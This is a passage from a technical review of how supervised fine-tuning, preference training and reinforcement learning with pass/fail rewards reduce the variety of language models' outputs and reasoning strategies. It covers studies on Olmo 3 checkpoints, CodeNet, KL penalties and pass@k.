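*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that invalid reasoning traces vastly outnumber valid ones, so if reasoning does narrow, most of what disappears could be errors.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) makes a related case for format enforcement, arguing that it excludes only invalid outputs if the prompt and the expected output match the enforced format. "Invalid" here means that an output breaks the format, not that its reasoning is unsound. The conclusion is therefore compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' warning that sound reasoning may break a format's rules.

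A model can also lose some valid ways of reasoning without becoming less accurate, because many problems have several valid paths to one correct answer, as *PLDiv* (2026) notes. For actions, *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* offers a way to detect such a loss by calculating how much variety a policy of the same accuracy could have kept.

A loss can persist only if training has built it into the weights, and even then it may be a habit of using the interface rather than a way of reasoning. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions with ranked lists. Its accuracy on short-answer questions fell from 43.2% to 1.2% because it kept producing lists, and the scoring software couldn't extract an answer from them. Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions caused no such drop, and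 the model then scored 46.3% on short-answer questions.

Skills learned in a narrow format can also carry over to other formats. In *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), models trained on easier versions of hard open-ended problems and then attempted the originals. Their accuracy on the originals was 11.1% after training with four answer choices, 15.5% with ten, and 18.9% with fill-in-the-blank versions. Less restrictive formats transferred better, but even the four-choice version taught the models something useful outside that format. These figures don't measure how varied the reasoning was.

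### A test that would separate the explanations

A clean test would vary the interface separately in training and in use. The experimenter would train some copies of one model through a narrow interface, with perhaps three commands, and others through a broad one, such as a full shell, using the same tasks and the same amount of training. Every copy would then attempt the same new tasks through both interfaces, and the experimenter would count the strategies in its correct reasoning traces. The table gives four possible results, using invented numbers of effective strategies.

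| What narrows reasoning | Trained narrow, used narrow | Trained narrow, used broad | Trained broad, used narrow | Trained broad, used broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Narrow use, whatever the training | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Narrow training, but only in narrow use | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Narrow training, in any use | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The five-step argument needs a result like the one in the bottom row. The starting model should also attempt the tasks through both interfaces, because broad training might reduce variety too, and comparing only the trained copies would miss a loss they share. The tasks have to be solvable through either interface, and the analysis should cover only those that every copy solves fairly often. The experimenter should remove tool calls from the traces before sorting them, so that the same strategy with a different command doesn't count as a new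 one.

To find out which route is responsible, the experimenter could change one feature at a time. First-turn traces can't reflect differences in what the agents have observed, because no agent has acted yet. For later turns, the experimenter could adapt a method from *State-OPD* and treat two histories as the same if their actions and observations match, even if the reasoning differed. To hold the observations constant, the experimenter could then replay one history to every agent, without the earlier reasoning, and sample new traces.

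No published study appears to have run this test. Several have crossed training conditions with test conditions, but none measured the variety of reasoning.

| Study | What varied in training | What varied in testing | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One harness or three | The harness | Success |
| Mittal and colleagues | Prompt and feedback | Prompt and feedback | Reward |
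| Taveekitworachai and colleagues | Answer format | Answer format | Accuracy |
| Engländer and colleagues | Narrow or broad set of tasks | Narrow or broad set of tasks | Success and use of planted solutions |

The experiment by Engländer and colleagues comes closest to measuring variety, because they gave each agent ten attempts per task. They fine-tuned one model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, using about 20,000 training turns for each. On AppWorld with planted solutions, the narrowly trained model solved more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but fewer within ten attempts (65.8% against 69.0%). The same crossover occurred on unmodified AppWorld. On the broader command-line tasks, the narrowly trained model trailed slightly on one attempt and by about three points within ten.

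Engländer and colleagues conclude that narrow training shrinks the range of solutions an agent explores. This is plausible, but pass@k curves can cross in this way without any difference in strategy, as they did for models A and B earlier. The two sets of training tasks also came from different sources, so they differed in more than breadth.

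## Training on few teachers or few demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning reproduces the proportions in its examples because of the loss that it minimizes. This is usually cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y | x) over the examples, where q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to output y for input x. If a source produces outputs with distribution p, the expected loss on one input is

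E[−log q] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the source's entropy, which training can't change. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which measures how far the model is from the source and is zero only when the two distributions match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model copies the source exactly. If a teacher solves the tower problem with the nine-cube strategy 95% of the time and by casework 5% of the time, a perfect copy will use them in the same proportions, so training can work as intended and still produce a model as narrow as its teacher.

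The same loss also discourages a model from dropping methods that its source uses only occasionally. For example, if the source sometimes uses casework, the KL divergence grows without limit as the model's probability of using casework approaches zero.

A second teacher broadens the examples only if it behaves differently from the first. Two teachers that both favor the nine-cube strategy 95 to 5 produce a pool of examples with about 1.2 effective strategies. If one of them favors casework 95 to 5 instead, the pool is evenly split and has 2 effective strategies. So a developer can't judge a dataset's breadth from the number of teachers alone, and even less from the number of examples.

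### Following one model family through its training

Early work concentrated on preference training. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that this training made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) then tested two earlier generations of Olmo models on story writing after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both reduced variety, DPO by much more, and the final reinforcement learning stage had little effect.

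Karouzos and colleagues applied the same approach to Olmo 3, with more branches and more tasks. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from one base model:

- The base model itself.
- Three checkpoints from the reasoning branch, one each after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The two teachers for the fine-tuning stage were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
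- Three checkpoints from an instruction branch with the same stages. Its fine-tuning started from the reasoning branch's fine-tuned checkpoint and used about 2.2 million further examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- Six checkpoints from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, each with rewards from one domain, such as mathematics or code.

Each checkpoint produced 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, which covered summarization, code, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, story writing and contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The experimenters deleted the reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so their figures describe only final answers. Their main measure was the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's value,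 averaged over the tasks.

| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, two teachers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction, several sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 in the middle row is relative to the base model, but the instruction branch started its fine-tuning from a checkpoint that had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Fine-tuning on the broader data raised its variety from 38% of the base model's value to 62%. After this stage, the instruction branch was more varied than the other branch on 13 of the 15 tasks. The same training method therefore reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another.

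Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the sources of the data, and advise developers who value varied outputs not to distill from only one or two teachers. The explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in other ways. The instruction data left out reasoning traces and added examples of function calling, and the models trained on it had already been fine-tuned once. Isolating the effect of the number of teachers would require varying it while keeping the prompts, format and starting model the same. The study couldn't do this because it used checkpoints that others had trained.

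The advantage of broader data also didn't last through DPO, which removed much more variety from the instruction branch than from the reasoning branch and left the instruction branch with slightly less. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reasoning branch had little variety left to lose. On this evidence, broader fine-tuning data delays the loss of variety but may not prevent it if preference training follows.

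This may also explain part of the disagreement with Peeperkorn and colleagues about which stage reduces diversity most, since the effect of DPO depends on how much diversity the earlier stages have left. It doesn't explain the whole disagreement. On story writing, the task closest to theirs, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 49 points of the Olmo 3 instruction branch's loss and DPO for only 9. The two studies used different models, preference data and measures.

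The 93% in the bottom row should also be read with caution, because most of the models trained only by reinforcement learning had changed little in other respects. A model that still makes most of the base model's mistakes will naturally keep much of the base model's variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these models answered between 50% and 61% correctly on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final reasoning model.

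The size of the loss also depends on the measure. Su and colleagues recommend against using the average distance between embeddings. The Vendi score also fell, from about 3.4 effective outputs per prompt to about 1.8, but it used the same embeddings, so it isn't independent confirmation. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects whether one answer implies or contradicts another. By this measure, the reasoning branch's stories lost almost no variety (1.16 in the base model and 1.12 at the end), although the average distance between their embeddings fell by 63%. The branch's GSM8K answers became more alike by both measures.

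### How much of the loss was errors

Outputs can become less diverse because the model makes fewer errors or because its correct outputs become more alike. To distinguish these causes, Karouzos and colleagues computed the average distance between outputs on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
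|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

These shares depend on how the experimenters compare correct answers. General text embeddings may place two Python functions close together just because both are Python functions. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of programs, by breaking each into its syntactic parts and counting the parts that two programs share. By this measure, the average distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final reasoning model. That is a large loss on a task where most of the change measured with embeddings was attributed to errors. However, the two averages cover different sets of problems, because the base model solved only about a fifth of the MBPP tasks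 on a typical attempt.

On GSM8K, correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7 for the base model and 1.3 for the final reasoning model. The minimum score is 1, so correct answers were already fairly similar before post-training and the score could not fall much. Once the reasoning trace is deleted, the remaining solution is often a tidy summary, and two summaries can look alike even when the model tried very different approaches.

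The loss of diversity made repeated attempts less useful. Karouzos and colleagues compared the mathematics model trained only by reinforcement learning with the final reasoning model, run with its reasoning switched off. Both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on one attempt, but the first model's correct answers were about twice as far apart. Within 16 attempts, the first model solved 79% of the problems and the second solved 68%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the first model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the second's by 7.

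Karouzos and colleagues take these gains as evidence that variety among correct solutions is valuable, but different routes to the same answer can't directly change a majority vote, which counts only final answers. Voting works better when wrong attempts give different answers and when the model's successes are spread over many problems. A model with more varied correct solutions may tend to have both properties, in which case the variety would accompany the gains without causing them.

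### Switching the reasoning off

The reasoning branch was trained on different data from the instruction branch, and it also writes a long trace before answering. To test whether writing the trace makes the answers less diverse, Karouzos and colleagues kept the weights fixed and started each response with an empty reasoning block, so the model had to answer immediately.

The table compares the final reasoning model with and without its reasoning. Quality is accuracy for the first three tasks. For summaries, it is how often a language-model judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary, and for stories, how often the judge preferred the model's story to the base model's.

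| Task | Distance, base model | Distance, with reasoning | Distance, without | Quality, with reasoning | Quality, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 93% | 75% |
| Geometry problems | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 51% | 20% |
| HumanEval | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 88% | 56% |
| Stories | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 97% | 93% |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38% | 13% |
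| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 98% | 50% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that switching off the reasoning did not restore variety, and that the loss is therefore built into the weights. Their figures for mathematics and code support this. Without reasoning, accuracy fell steeply, which should have increased variety by adding new mistakes, but the answers stayed as similar as before or became more similar.

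The summaries don't fit this conclusion. Without reasoning, they became much more varied on all three summarization tasks, and on TL;DR they closed most of the gap in variety with the base model. They also became much worse, so the extra variety may consist mostly of bad summaries. Summaries have no automatic quality check that experimenters could use to remove the bad ones and measure variety again.

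Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that starting with an empty reasoning block also puts the model in a situation its training didn't prepare it for. More importantly for agents, the test measures how reasoning affects the variety of answers. It doesn't show whether distillation from two teachers narrowed the reasoning itself, because the experimenters either deleted the reasoning traces or prevented the model from writing them. They leave the variety of reasoning paths to future work.

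### When the examples are varied

If fine-tuning copies its source, a varied source should produce a varied model. Skobelev and colleagues tested this prediction with human-written examples. Their collision ratio, R, is above 1 when a model is more repetitive than its target and below 1 when it is more varied.

They also prove a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. If C(p) and C(q) are the collision probabilities of the target and the model, then

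|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q),

with the divergence in nats. The proof considers pairs of outputs. The chance that a pair matches can differ between target and model by no more than the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A pair of independent outputs has twice the divergence of a single output, so the factors of two cancel.

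Suppose people choose evenly between two answers and a model chooses between them 90 to 10. The collision probability is 0.50 for people and 0.82 for the model, a gap of 0.32. The divergence is 0.51 nats, so the bound on the gap is 0.71. If further training brings the model to 60–40, the gap shrinks to 0.02 and the bound to 0.14. The divergence is the part of the training loss that a model can reduce, so as the expected loss approaches its minimum, the model's variety must approach the target's, whether it starts too high or too low.

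The converse doesn't hold. If people favor answer A over B 90 to 10 and the model favors B over A 90 to 10, R is exactly 1, even though the model is wrong about which answer is more common.

A model trained on few examples can miss the target's variety even if the examples are a fair sample. If a model reproduces the proportions in n training examples drawn from the evenly split population, its expected collision probability is 0.5 + 0.5/n. With one example it always gives the same answer, so R is 2. R averages 1.1 with ten examples and 1.01 with a hundred. A trained model overproduces whichever answer happened to be more common in its sample, although these errors cancel out across many training runs.

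Skobelev and colleagues give a general version of this calculation:

E[R] = 1 + [variance + squared bias + alignment] / C(p).

Variance measures how much independently trained copies of the model differ, and bias is the difference between their average and the target. Both terms push R above 1. Alignment is twice the sum, over all outputs, of the target's probability times the bias. It is negative if the copies give too little probability to the target's common outputs, which can happen if the starting model spreads its probability very widely. R can then fall below 1. Skobelev and colleagues observed errors in both directions when they trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages.

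They next fine-tuned four open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a person's background, such as age, sex, region and education, followed by a survey question with fixed options. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too repetitive on every survey, with median values of R between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had medians close to 1. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

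Three thousand examples is surprisingly few. On one of the surveys, the American General Social Survey, the experimenters evaluated 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group, so 3,000 examples amount to less than one per combination. The models must have carried over something about how people's answers vary from one question or group to another. After training on the full data, the medians also stayed within 8% of 1 when the experimenters compared the models only with respondents whose answers they had kept out of training. The experimenters did not test the models on questions absent from the training data.

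Smaller training sets could do harm. Qwen3.5-2B's median R on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 at one small sample size before returning to 1. A developer who stopped at that sample size might have concluded that fine-tuning destroys variety.

The experiment closest to an agent's work used CodeNet, a collection of programs people submitted to programming contests. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on accepted Python solutions, had each model write 32 programs per problem, and compared the programs' structure. Their similarity score is lower when it takes more edits to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, and it ignores comments and variable names.

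| Model | Median R before | Median R after | Outputs that parse, before | Outputs that parse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

Gemma 3 4B became more varied, the two Qwen models became less varied, and Gemma 2 2B barely changed. The starting values for the Qwen models come from the minority of their outputs that parse as Python, so they may not reflect the models' ordinary behavior. The experimenters also didn't check whether the generated programs solve the problems, so a model could match the variety of correct human programs partly by writing incorrect ones.

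The mathematical bound is of little use for outputs this long. The divergence of a complete output is the sum of the divergences at each token, and the bound is uninformative once this sum reaches 1 nat, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. For the bound to be informative for a reasoning trace of 2,000 tokens, the average divergence per token would have to stay below 0.0005 nats. Skobelev and colleagues note that the bound isn't informative for their CodeNet results, so the evidence for those results is only experimental.

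### Narrower than what?

The Olmo 3 and CodeNet results differ mainly in what the experimenters compared the fine-tuned model with. Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with its base model and found that fine-tuning removed most of the variety, while Skobelev and colleagues compared their model with the source of the CodeNet examples and found that fine-tuning corrected the variety.

Suppose a base model gives answers with 4 effective choices, two teachers together have 1.5, and the fine-tuned student also has 1.5. The student has lost 62.5% of the base model's effective choices, but its collision ratio relative to its teachers is 1, so fine-tuning preserved the teachers' diversity, which was already low. The reasoning branch of Olmo 3 may be a case of this kind, but checking would require sampling QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on the same prompts, which Karouzos and colleagues did not do. The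 instruction branch's partial recovery is what we would expect if its new examples were more varied than its starting point.

If a developer has too small a sample from a varied source, such as a few hundred answers from a large population, more data from that source brings the model's variety closer to the right level. If the source is itself narrow, more data only makes the model copy it more exactly, so a model trained on 2.3 million traces from two similar teachers can have little more variety than the teachers do. The same applies to an agent's demonstrations of games or web searches, and to rollouts recorded in a single harness, except that these also teach particular actions.

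Neither study measured reasoning traces. CodeNet programs are the closest substitute because a program's structure partly reveals the method behind it, but programs with quite different structures can implement the same method.

### Whether the loss spreads to other tasks

A developer who fine-tunes an agent on one kind of work may also use it for others. The reasoning branch of Olmo 3 lost variety on all 15 tasks tested. On nine of them, the training and test texts shared almost no long phrases, so the models can't simply have memorized answers. But the training data wasn't limited to one subject, so the result doesn't show how far the effects of training on narrow data would spread.

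The six models trained only by reinforcement learning are a better test of this, although they did not learn from demonstrations. The table shows how much of the base model's average distance the mathematics and code models kept on four kinds of task very different from their training tasks. The later versions trained for longer.

| Model | News summaries | Everyday instructions | Stories | Contested values |
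|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72% | 97% | 101% | 96% |
| Mathematics, later version | 72% | 100% | 101% | 98% |
| Code | 69% | 56% | 99% | 90% |
| Code, later version | 70% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

Some of the narrowing did spread. All four models lost about 30% of their variety on news summaries. The judge rated the two earlier models' summaries almost the same as the base model's, so better quality doesn't explain the loss there. The four models lost almost no variety on stories. On everyday instructions, the original code model lost nearly half its variety, but the later version lost only 2% despite its longer training. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could come from chance or from changes to the training recipe.

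Karouzos and colleagues also report that, across all 15 tasks, the kind of reward predicts how much variety a model loses. On average, the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, the code model kept 88%, and the mathematics model fell in between. One task, predicting a program's output, raises the 99% considerably, because the instruction-following model's answers on it were twice as far apart as the base model's. Without that task, the averages for instruction following and code would be about 93% and 89%, a small difference between single runs.

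Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow subject detectably changes how a model processes even unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, with training sets that included risky financial advice and false facts about baking. The experimenters fed 10,000 samples of ordinary text to each model and to its original version. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. The average difference often clearly indicated the training subject. When they amplified it in a model trained to express a liking for cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

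A shift that is the same for every input could make a model's outputs more alike, because it pulls them all in one direction. The experiments don't show that this happens at ordinary strength. The researchers had to amplify the shift to get such obvious effects, and they measured how easily an observer could identify the training subject, not how varied the outputs were. They attribute the shift to overfitting on examples that all share one theme. When they removed it from the activations, the models got worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly prevented the shift, but sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well.

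Narrow examples may also teach less durable behavior. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) taught two models to refuse harmful requests, using four sets of responses that ranged from a single fixed template to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety scores and lost their safety faster in later fine-tuning, even when the new data was unrelated to safety. If narrow habits of reasoning fade in the same way, a developer could restore some of the lost diversity by training further on broader data, but Huang and colleagues measured only how often the models responded safely.

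## Training on a single verifiable reward

Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model toward using strategies in the same proportions as its training examples. A pass/fail reward doesn't specify how often to use each correct strategy, so the final mix depends on the model's starting point and on how the algorithm updates it.

### Why the more common strategy pulls ahead

Suppose a model solves the tower problem by the nine-cube strategy 50% of the time and by casework 30% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward, J, is 0.8. For simplicity, treat these as three options with scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change each score on average in proportion to

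∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J).

| Outcome | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-cube strategy, correct | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.10 |
| Casework, correct | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| Error | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

Each correct attempt earns the same credit, but the nine-cube strategy earns credit more often because it appears more often. Adding these changes to the scores raises the nine-cube strategy from 50% to 53.1% and casework from 30% to only 30.6%.

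With very small steps, the training path can be calculated exactly. While errors remain, each correct strategy's score z rises at a rate proportional to its probability, so exp(−z) falls at the same rate for both strategies and the difference exp(−z₂) − exp(−z₁) stays constant. As training continues, z₁ grows without limit while z₂ levels off.

| Success rate | Nine-cube strategy | Casework | Errors |
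|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 59.3% | 30.7% | 10.0% |
| 99% | 78.1% | 20.9% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 90.4% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

Casework's share rises slightly, then falls by two thirds, although casework earns full reward throughout. Nearly all of that fall comes after the model is right 90% of the time. Updates also shrink as errors disappear, so a run that stops early keeps both strategies. In the original version of GRPO, updates shrink less because it divides each attempt's credit by the standard deviation of the rewards. At a 99% success rate, that raises the credit for a correct attempt from 0.01 to about 0.1.

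*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the expected-return objective, whereas others had blamed too little exploration or weak regularization. It proposes inverse probability scaling as a fix. In the example, dividing each change by the option's probability would give both correct strategies +0.20 and keep their odds at 5 to 3.

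A real language model has no separate score for each strategy. Its strategies share weights, so training on one may strengthen or weaken another. The example therefore gives no way to predict how fast a given model's range of strategies will narrow.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Many training recipes subtract a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), for moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting model. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty is

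π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two correct answers have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both by the same factor and their odds stay as they were. With β = 0.1, the tower example ends at 62.5% nine-cube and 37.5% casework, with almost no errors. The odds are still 5 to 3, whereas the unpenalized gradient kept widening them.

The penalty guards against collapse only in a very weak sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as a safeguard, with a proof that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimum, and the policy therefore "cannot collapse". The proof is correct, but a strategy with a probability of one in a million meets its condition and would almost never turn up in 256 attempts.

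*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Equal rewards preserve the reference policy's imbalances as well as its variety. If the reference policy favors one correct strategy over another by 99 to 1, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β. Unequal rewards are worse, because the odds between two answers change exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A pure pass/fail check gives all correct answers the same reward, but a small bonus for format or brevity would create such differences.

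The objective favors concentration in the sense that it never spreads probability evenly over correct answers, but it doesn't by itself make the probabilities of equally rewarded answers more uneven than they were. At least two other problems could cause that.

One is sampling. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that training can only reward the correct answers it samples. They prove that correct answers with a higher starting probability are more likely to be reinforced. If the model uses a strategy 5% of the time, eight rollouts will all miss it about 66% of the time. If training treats the missing strategy as earning 0 while a competitor earns 1, the odds against it grow by the same factor of 22,000 at β = 0.1.

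A model may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case. A model might be able to reach either a broad policy with 98% success, at a KL divergence of 0.3 nats from the reference, or a narrow one with 99% success at 2 nats. The narrow policy scores higher when 0.01 > 1.7β, which means when the KL penalty coefficient β is below about 0.006. A small penalty therefore lets a slight gain in accuracy outweigh a large loss of variety.

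Researchers often set the penalty to zero anyway, as in the main experiments on both sides of the dispute described next.

### Base models catch up over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they can already solve. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that others had trained with GRPO. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

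The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

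Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, those with success rates below 5%. The base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows results over the course of the GRPO run, on problems not used in training.

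| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

These figures are more mixed than the paper's summary, which reports that base models consistently score higher at large k. After 150 steps, the trained model was less than a point behind the base model on Omni-MATH and a point ahead on MATH500. Three of the six algorithms compared finished slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts, and all six did on MATH500. The trained model fell clearly behind later in training, after single-attempt accuracy had made most of its gains.

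Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped a little, but the base model still did better.

Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. They measured how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model, token by token, and found that they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write. This test covered only two problems, with 16 responses each. It also can't distinguish a familiar strategy from a new one written in familiar language.

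Distillation instead widened the range of problems a model could solve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of two teachers for Olmo 3's reasoning branch, and that branch's answers became much more alike. Training on a single strong teacher can therefore widen the set of problems a model solves, but may also make its answers less varied.

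### Training on problems the model can already solve

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. Their argument starts from how quickly pass@k saturates. Suppose a problem produces one success in eight rollouts. If its true success rate is 1/8, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

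1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Once a model solves a problem at least occasionally, further training on that problem can raise single-attempt accuracy and concentrate the policy, but it has no room to raise pass@256. By this standard, most updates in an ordinary run are overtraining, because they go to such problems.

One success in eight rollouts gives a noisy estimate of the success rate, but the model would still very likely solve the problem within 256 attempts. The chance is 99.9% if every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, though that assumption is optimistic for very hard problems. Zero successes in eight is weaker evidence that the model cannot solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight rollouts about two thirds of the time, so a group of problems with zero successes includes many that the model can solve.

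Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes, or epochs, through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The share of training weight on problems with seven or eight successes grew from 16% to 64%. After epoch 5, success on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. On two harder collections, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, the average results were:

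| | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Over the last three quarters of the run, the score with one attempt rose 0.4 points, while the score with 256 attempts fell 4.6 points. This is consistent with the late losses in Yue and colleagues' run and with the tower example, where casework lost most of its share after accuracy was already high.

The total can also fall even though the model solves some problems it previously failed. Across AIME 2025, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, the starting model failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. By epoch 2, the model had solved 70 of them at least once. Many of these successes may be luck, because if a problem's success rate hasn't changed, a lone success is as likely to fall in the later set of 256 attempts as in the earlier one. Only 27 of the 70 problems were solved two or more times, and only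 three were solved five or more times. Chen and colleagues calculate that five or more successes would happen by chance about 3% of the time for any one problem.

The losses are better established. By epoch 20, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the starting model could not solve, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the starting model could. The starting model had solved 32 of those 152 at least five times. The net loss was 114 problems, or 11.7% of the collection.

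Chen and colleagues found stronger support for the overtraining account by restricting which problems the model learned from. When they updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. Ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal from a group of eight failures, so they gave each failure a reward of −1. These updates made the sampled errors less likely without rewarding any correct solutions.

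This rules out the strong reading of Yue and colleagues' result, that a pass/fail reward can only change how often a model solves problems it could already solve within a few hundred attempts. Their observation that the usual way of applying the reward tends to shrink that set of problems still stands. The evidence on both sides comes mostly from models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues ran each of their methods only once.

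Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, show that overtraining on one problem can also reduce the variety of a model's answers to others. They counted the distinct final answers that two models produced over a whole training run, then drew the same number of attempts from the untrained models. The models in training gave fewer distinct answers, even on problems they had never solved, where GRPO provides no direct signal. They also ended up solving fewer training problems than the untrained models did with the same number of attempts. All the answers to an unsolved problem are wrong, but losing variety among them still matters for learning, because a model that repeats one wrong answer is less likely to find the right one.

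### What falling entropy shows

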